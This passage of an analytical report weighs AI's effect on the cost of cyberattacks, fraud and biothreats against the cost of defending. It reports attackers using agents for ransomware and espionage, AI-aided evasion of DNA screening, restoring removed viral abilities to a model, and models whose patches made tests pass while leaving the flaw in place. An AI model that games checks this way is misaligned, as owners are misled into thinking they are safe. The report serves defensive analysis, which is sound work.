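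Axios also describes JadePuffer, a case in which one attacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. An agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds. However, an analyst at the security company Expel pointed out that the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery, and that the model may have made up the bitcoin address. If it did, the attacker couldn't have collected a ransom.

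Guru and colleagues gave their highest score, 100, to a group that used Claude Code to spy on government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent decided what to probe and moved between systems by itself, while people set the goals and controlled the final removal of data. The group used AI for 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used it for about as many. Unlike them, the group had software that let the agent carry out many of these steps in sequence. CSIS thinks a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible, so the case is poor evidence of what a beginner could do.

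None of these cases provides an average. Security companies tend to publish striking attacks, and many failed attempts never come to anyone's attention.

### How large the losses were to begin with

Measuring an increase in losses requires an estimate of earlier losses. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some of the headline figures come from security vendors, who have a commercial interest in large numbers. GovAI's own estimate is about $500 billion, made up of $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and recovery costs for businesses, and $100 billion spent on defence.

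The figures for individuals and businesses come from an American and a British survey, scaled up to the whole world. Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police, but fraud in the United States may be a poor guide to fraud in India or Brazil. GovAI gives a 90 per cent interval for the damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the damage by 20 per cent, that would add about $100 billion, enough to reach thresholds at which some AI companies would consider further safeguards. But that increase is only a ninth of the interval's width, and GovAI concludes that it can't be detected directly from existing data.

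A change can be measured even when the starting level is uncertain. If a survey misses half of all losses every year, a 20 per cent rise still appears as 20 per cent. But the missing share can vary from year to year, and a few very large losses can dominate a small sample. GovAI's total also includes spending on defence, so it could rise because companies bought more protection, even if they lost less to criminals.

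### Data that would identify an effect

GovAI recommends watching narrower indicators, such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI and changes in the labour market for fraud. Labour market changes could reveal savings even if the number of victims stayed the same. For example, if the romance-baiting gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied came to need fewer chat workers per dollar stolen, that would be a fairly direct sign of lower costs.

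To separate AI's effect from everything else that changes, researchers need a comparison group. They could take attacks that AI makes much cheaper and similar attacks that it hardly affects, and follow both before and after a capable open-weight model comes out:

estimated effect = change in the first group − change in the second group.

Suppose scams in a language that few fraudsters speak rose by 60 per cent after the release, while the same scams in English rose by 20 per cent. The difference of 40 percentage points would be a fair estimate of how much AI translation had added, but only if the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate and victims' willingness to report had changed equally in both languages.

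Decoy systems could provide more consistent counts than victims' reports if their operators kept the number and design of the decoys fixed. Investigators could also examine a random sample of incidents for traces of AI, which would give a minimum estimate of the share of attacks that involved it. To calculate the cost per successful attack, they would need attackers' own records, such as chat logs and data from seized servers, showing both failed and successful attempts, the hours worked and the fees paid.

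## How defenders' costs have changed

Software makers, companies and governments can use the same models as attackers, so cheaper attacks don't necessarily leave them worse off. But who gains doesn't depend only on the price of each side's tools. Defenders have to protect every target because an attacker needs only one that is open, but a single fix protects everyone who installs it. It is therefore more useful to compare the cost of one more successful attack with the cost of preventing it.

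### One repair and ten thousand owners

Suppose that n organisations use a program with a flaw. Someone pays F once to find and repair the flaw, and each organisation pays i to test the repair and install it. The whole defence costs

F + n × i.

Suppose finding and repairing a flaw costs $5,000 (F), and testing and installing the fix costs $50 each time (i) and must be done 10,000 times (n). The total is $505,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding and repairing the flaw by 90 per cent, the total falls by less than 1 per cent, to $500,500. If AI instead halves the cost of testing and installing the fix, the total falls to $255,000.

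Each organisation that installs the patch also raises the cost of attacking the rest. If a share u of organisations remains unpatched and attackers can't tell which ones, their cost per success rises from C/p to C/(p × u). A complete attack on AISI's simulated company network cost an estimated $131 in model fees. At that price, a success would cost $262 if half the targets were unpatched and $2,620 if only 5 per cent were. Attackers who can cheaply scan for unpatched systems avoid most of this increase.

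Suppose that, without the repair, attackers would break into 100 of the organisations at $131 each, and each victim would lose $50,000. The defenders spend $505,000 on the repair, almost 39 times the $13,100 that the attackers would have spent. The repair is still well worth it for the defenders, because it prevents $5 million in losses.

That holds only if attackers would have used the flaw. Attackers are known to exploit only about one recorded flaw in 73, according to figures in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If defenders spent $505,000 on each of 73 flaws and attackers would have used only one, defenders would spend $36.9 million to save $5 million. In this example, knowing which flaws attackers will use is worth far more than cheaper repairs. However, the share of flaws exploited is low partly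 because owners fix some of them in time.

### Finding flaws and checking the reports

AI has most clearly helped defenders with finding weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers had several models search a test copy of their own research platform for weaknesses, assuming that the intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access. For under £150 in fees, one model found a five-step chain that let such a user reach other people's data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in fees.

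Labour must have cost far more than that. Three people working on the exercise full time at £60 an hour would have cost £14,400, and halving the model fees would then have cut the total by only 3 per cent.

Pointing a coding agent at the platform's source code was the easiest method for the engineers to start, but it took the most human time in the end. The agent produced many reports rated "high" or "critical". Many of the reported problems were less serious than their ratings or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports. Having an agent attempt attacks on the running system took more preparation but gave more reliable results.

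The exercise also tested the institute's alarms, which were missing from the simulated networks it had used to measure attacks. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the results of a much larger search. Under its Project Glasswing, selected organisations use the Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain each program. A post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the count from May, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives that month's number of candidate flaws.

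| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repair released | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, only 17 per cent of the total, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed candidates include duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

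Maintainers have had a worse experience with unchecked reports. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl had published 34 of the reports they received. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Six of the 25 assessed reports (24 per cent) were therefore real flaws, so the maintainers read about four reports for each one, compared with just over one at the firms' confirmation rate. Curl is an unusually hard test because it is already heavily audited.

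Duplicate reports added to the work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports by 8 October, all to projects that had asked for them. On 2 November, Anthropic counted only 3,225 after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures measure the same thing, about a third of the unverified reports were repeats or mistakes. Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck interprets the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

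An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence of independent discovery. It identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. With so many flaws rated critical or high, Claude's ratings would give maintainers little help in deciding which to repair first.

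Checking reports before sending them seems to help get flaws repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a small German service, run by Cornelißen's own website, that verifies every finding and sends the maintainer a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. The checking limits how many flaws the service can report, and these projects may have been easier to deal with than Anthropic's 680.

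### Writing the repair

By November maintainers had released repairs for 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent in May. VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs because it includes only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Poireault adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws. Cornelißen compared the sources and found that the 629 repairs include VulnCheck's 217. The larger figure covers every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic.

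The trend also depends heavily on the choice of count. Between the update that Garrity analysed in September and the one in November, the number marked "fixed" rose by only 15, but the number of released repairs rose from 421 to 629. Repairs were continuing, though they were far behind the reports. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, used the small rise in the "fixed" count to argue that repairs had stalled.

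From 22 May to 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of repairs by just over three. The queue of reported but unrepaired flaws therefore almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if no more reports arrived. Some of those reports are false alarms or concern bugs that don't need fixing, so the real queue is shorter. The figures omit the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

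AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but the repairs need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program worked. Both models had a low success rate. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that made the tests pass but left the cause of the flaw in place.

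The researchers, who work at the password company 1Password, conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do damage than to fix known flaws. Their six cases were difficult and most flaws are simpler, so the evidence for such a broad claim is weak. The condition for saving labour is the same as for Musser's propaganda posts. If checking a machine-written repair takes a quarter of the time needed to write one by hand, AI saves labour only when more than one repair in four is good. A bad repair that passes the check does more harm than one that is caught, because owners think they are safe.

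### Installing it

Large software companies can pay for more engineers and computing, so the number of repairs they release has risen faster. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft's October release contained more repairs than the company issued in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the large number of flaws found. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that the company had released more than 5,100 repairs in 2026 by November, compared with around 100 a month a year earlier.

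Microsoft's customers then have to install the repairs. Krebs notes that corporate security teams often test updates first, in case they disrupt other software. Windows updates arrive in bundles, so the work probably hasn't grown 14-fold, but each additional repair is another chance for something to break. If one repair in 10,000 disrupts an important system, the chance of at least one disruption is 1 per cent in a month with 100 repairs and 13 per cent in a month with 1,400.

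Companies could install the most urgent repairs first, but they would still need the others. By October, the US government's list of exploited flaws included just 26 from 2026 in Microsoft products, or about one for every 150 repairs. An executive at the security company Fortra advised teams to begin with those. That is sensible, but a flaw gets onto the list only after someone has exploited it. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, so owners need to install each repair before attackers learn to exploit that flaw.

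Installing patches in a hurry can also disrupt systems. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies saw any evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. But the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA outage to patching. AI had helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Clayton said some systems had failed to restart properly after the repairs.

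The link is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix but did not say what the fix was for. Several experts told Reuters that rushed patching was probably a major factor in such failures. One said that emergency repairs now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The experts were describing a general danger and had not investigated these outages.

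In software, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them and installing the updates. Open-source projects lack people to check reports and write fixes. Large companies have more people for both tasks, but their customers struggle to keep up with the updates. For the 10,000 organisations in the first example, AI would save the most by testing updates automatically and restoring systems when an update fails.

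### Proving that a program can't crash

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, so it can show, within limits, that no flaws are left, which searching for flaws can never do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

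Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that would cost $4 million.

Dividing those 20 years by Claude's working time would not give a valid saving, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 team proved that the system's core meets a detailed specification, while Claude proved something narrower. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs rule out crashes and memory errors in 239 small test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A program without those errors can still behave incorrectly, for example by showing a customer someone else's bank statement.

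People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing correct behaviour and modelling the system accurately. Their company sells verification, so it benefits from this view, but the argument is sound. They also describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate some of the company's code into a formal language and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts. Attempting a proof can therefore lead to bug fixes even if nobody finishes it.

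A proof that a program is correct also depends on the software the program runs on. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a data-compression program verified with the proof checker Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. The proof is still useful because it leaves far less code to search for bugs.

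Proofs are worth the cost for widely used libraries, because the cost is part of F and every user shares the benefit. The proof has to be renewed when the code changes. This used to be prohibitively expensive, but a model can now do it. The installation cost, n × i, remains because owners still have to install the verified version.

### Catching fraud and false posts

Banks have to examine each payment for fraud, though nearly all are legitimate, because they can't fix customers' vulnerability to deception with a software patch. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls. We can learn little about cost from this one success without knowing how many payments were examined and how many legitimate ones were held up.

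Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 of these but also flags 0.5 per cent of the honest transfers, and each alarm costs the bank $10 in staff time to check. The table shows what happens if the detector improves or fraud becomes more common.

| Situation | Frauds stopped | False alarms | Checking cost per fraud stopped | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
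| Original detector | 90 | 5,000 | $566 | 10 |
| One-fifth as many false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | $121 | 10 |
| Original detector, twice as much fraud | 180 | 4,999 | $288 | 20 |

The false alarms make up almost all of the cost, so a model that produces fewer of them could save a bank more than one that costs half as much to run. If fraud doubles, the bank's total spending hardly changes, and the cost of stopping each fraud falls by half. The bank isn't necessarily better off, because twice as many frauds get through. False alarms also delay customers' payments and freeze their accounts. The same calculation applies to a phone company that blocks suspected scam calls, but the company has only seconds to decide.

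A fraud detector that uses AI to read the messages behind a payment might clear an honest customer in seconds, much as language models can screen phishing emails. But scammers can also use AI to coach a victim through the bank's questions, which would make the detector less accurate. Measuring the benefit therefore requires testing the detector against scammers who are adapting to it, not only on last year's cases.

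Social media platforms have a different problem, since each false post does little harm but costs almost nothing to write. By Musser's figures, an operation that skips review can produce a post for about 0.16 cents. A moderator paid $20 an hour who spends ten seconds checking that post costs the platform 5.6 cents, or 35 times as much, so platforms can't keep up by checking posts one at a time.

Defenders spend much less per post when they remove whole accounts. If a moderator spends ten minutes, at a cost of $3.33, establishing that an account is fake, that covers everything the account has published. For an account with 1,000 posts, this is a third of a cent per post. The operator also loses the account's followers and has to build a replacement. But mistakes are more serious, because a wrongly banned person loses a whole account instead of one post.

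### Screening orders for DNA

Most biological attacks would at some point require physical material, which gives defenders something to check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule. A supplier that screens orders compares them with known hazardous sequences and asks an expert to review suspicious matches.

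Almost every customer a supplier screens is honest, as in fraud detection. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on one order in 200, the checks add 25 cents to the average order. If one order in ten needs review, they add $5. Serious attempts at misuse are so rare that a supplier can't judge its screening by what it stopped last year, as a bank can. If screening cost $1 an order on a million orders a year and stopped one serious attempt each decade, each attempt stopped would cost $10 million, which would be very expensive for a bank stopping fraud but cheap for preventing an epidemic.

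Chan and colleagues think technology is weakening this control in two ways. AI can help design sequences that work like a known hazard but look different, and screening based on similarity may miss them. Every AI agent tested did better than the median expert on one benchmark that included an exercise in evading screening. Small synthesis machines that laboratories can own also increase the number of places where screening has to happen.

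Suppliers can respond by predicting what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles, though this would probably cost more per order and could raise more false alarms. Better software is less able to fix gaps in coverage, where some suppliers don't screen at all. As with unpatched computers, 95 per cent coverage stops most people who choose a supplier at random, but it is much less effective against somebody looking for a supplier that doesn't screen. A rule that applies to every supplier can therefore do more than a better detector at those that already screen.

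### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Unlike the other defences, AI companies' safeguards make attacks more expensive before they begin. The companies pay to build and run these safeguards, and honest users lose out when a filter blocks a legitimate request.

Security researchers are among the most affected, since their questions look much like an attacker's. SC Media quotes Anthropic's warning that real-time blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". One remedy is to check who is asking, and Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic now has three levels of access for defenders. This reduces the burden on the defenders Anthropic approves, but applying takes time, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

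Open-weight models limit how much any of this can cost an attacker. The most a safeguard can add is

cost per success with the best unrestricted alternative − cost per success with the safeguarded model.

Beyond that point the attacker switches to an open model, as Musser found for propagandists under monitoring. A complete attack on AISI's simulated network costs $131 with the strongest closed models and $460 with the open-weight Kimi K3, by rough estimates. The closed models' safeguards can therefore add at most about $329 to the cost of that attack. They add nothing to the cost of simpler attacks that a cheap open model can already carry out.

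The burden of filters on honest users has no such limit. If a company makes its filter stricter after attackers have left for an open model, it blocks more legitimate work and gains little except a better reputation. The best level of strictness therefore falls as open models catch up, unless the closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. This is why strong safeguards make most sense on the newest abilities, and in biology, where a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

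The delay they give defenders is also short. The leading open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. At the pace of repairs between May and November, maintainers would fix 9 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's queue in that time. A delay helps more if defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first.

Specialised biological models are harder to control than chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology and found that 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability through further training, but the resulting model was only modestly good. Leaving out the data made misuse harder, but anyone who downloads the model can do the extra training once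 and then share the result.

### The short run and the long run

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now a venture capitalist, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders, because companies can use it to find ten times as many vulnerabilities. GovAI also thinks AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, but it wants more data before concluding that.

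The pessimistic case is that finding flaws protects nobody until somebody repairs them and owners install the repairs. Attackers can run the same searches and don't have to wait for a maintainer, test an update or worry about breaking the target. In the short run, this argument seems stronger the more often attackers find the same flaws. There is little sign of this so far, as VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 recorded flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. The larger short-run danger is probably the growing number of published repairs that many owners have yet to install.

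The figures don't support an overall ratio of attack costs to defence costs. The two sides may pay similar amounts to search for flaws, since AISI's engineers spent under £150 in fees to find the five-step chain and an attack on the simulated network cost $131. But the targets differed, and neither figure includes labour. Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws but not the hours people spent checking and repairing them. A proper ratio would compare both sides' costs for the same flaw, from the first search to the last installation of the fix or the last theft.

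Over a longer period, software makers have an advantage over attackers because they see the code first. They can search it for flaws, or prove parts of it correct, before anyone uses it. This makes software safer only if they remove flaws faster than they add them. A product with 10,000 hidden flaws that gains 100 a month and loses 1,000 would have none left in about 11 months. If AI also led its maker to write four times as much code of the same quality, it would take nearly 17 months. A reader of Krebs' article on the October release wondered how large Microsoft's backlog was, and nobody outside the company can tell whether its monthly totals are close to their peak.

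Old equipment would benefit least, because factories, hospitals and small public agencies run many systems that nobody updates. Clayton told Congress that such systems are now ageing much faster. Attackers may therefore gain against them for years while well-maintained software becomes harder to break into. Higher spending on defence is also a loss. By GovAI's estimates, a 20 per cent rise in the $100 billion spent on defence each year would cost as much as a 5 per cent rise in victims' losses.

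The long-run argument is weaker for fraud, because a person who has learned to recognise one scam can still fall for the next. Banks and platforms have to keep paying for detection, and how well they do depends on whether their models improve faster than the scammers'. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect that the tools they worry about will also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. Those defences take much longer to test and distribute than a software update, so an early advantage for attackers would last longer and do more harm.
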